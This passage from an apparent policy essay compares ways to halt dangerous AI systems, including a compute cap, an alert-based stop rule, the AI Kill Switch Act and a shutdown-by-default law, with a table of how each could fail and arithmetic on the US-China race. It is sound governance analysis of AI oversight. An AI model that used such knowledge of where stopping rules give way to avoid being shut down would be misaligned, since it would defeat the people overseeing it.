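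A cap avoids much of the commitment problem because it applies before anyone sees a warning sign and doesn't require anyone to declare a system suspect. It still requires some judgement. Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot define capability research precisely, and a company could try to relabel some of it as safety work. But an auditor can settle a dispute about how a company used its chips more easily than one about a model's goals.

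The cap could make the decision to shut down a suspect system easier, because competitors under the same cap would gain less ground during the stop. It would not shut down a system that was already running, so a sensible policy could use a cap to slow everyone down and a separate stopping rule for a particular system.

| Design | What leads to a stop | Who decides | How it could give way |
|---|---|---|---|
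| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | A severe alert that nobody can clear in time | Staff on call | Managers classify fewer alerts as severe |
| Embedded evaluators | No automatic trigger | The company | The company disregards the findings |
| Amodei's blocking power | An unacceptable risk | The government | Officials tolerate more risk to stay ahead |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already occurred | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The Secretary chooses not to act |
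| Compute cap | None: the cap slows research | Legislators set the cap and auditors check it | Legislators raise the cap, or companies relabel research |

### When the government has a rival too

Moving the decision from a company to its government removes the fear of losing ground to domestic competitors, but not to China. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before ordering a stop. Both would bring useful knowledge, but they would also have reason to ask what China might gain from a stop.

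The AI Futures Project replies that domestic limits would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. If this halved China's pace, China would need a year to close a six-month American lead. After a four-month American halt, it would still need eight months to catch up, instead of two. The US government would still lose some of its lead, and it might not believe the estimate in a crisis.

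Legislators could make shutdown the default, so that keeping a system running would require a decision. After a defined incident, the system would stay off unless a named official certified in writing that it was safe enough to run, or that the country needed it despite the danger. The official could still give way to fear of a rival, but would have to take responsibility for that choice. Congress could also repeal the rule, though that takes longer than a private decision during an emergency.
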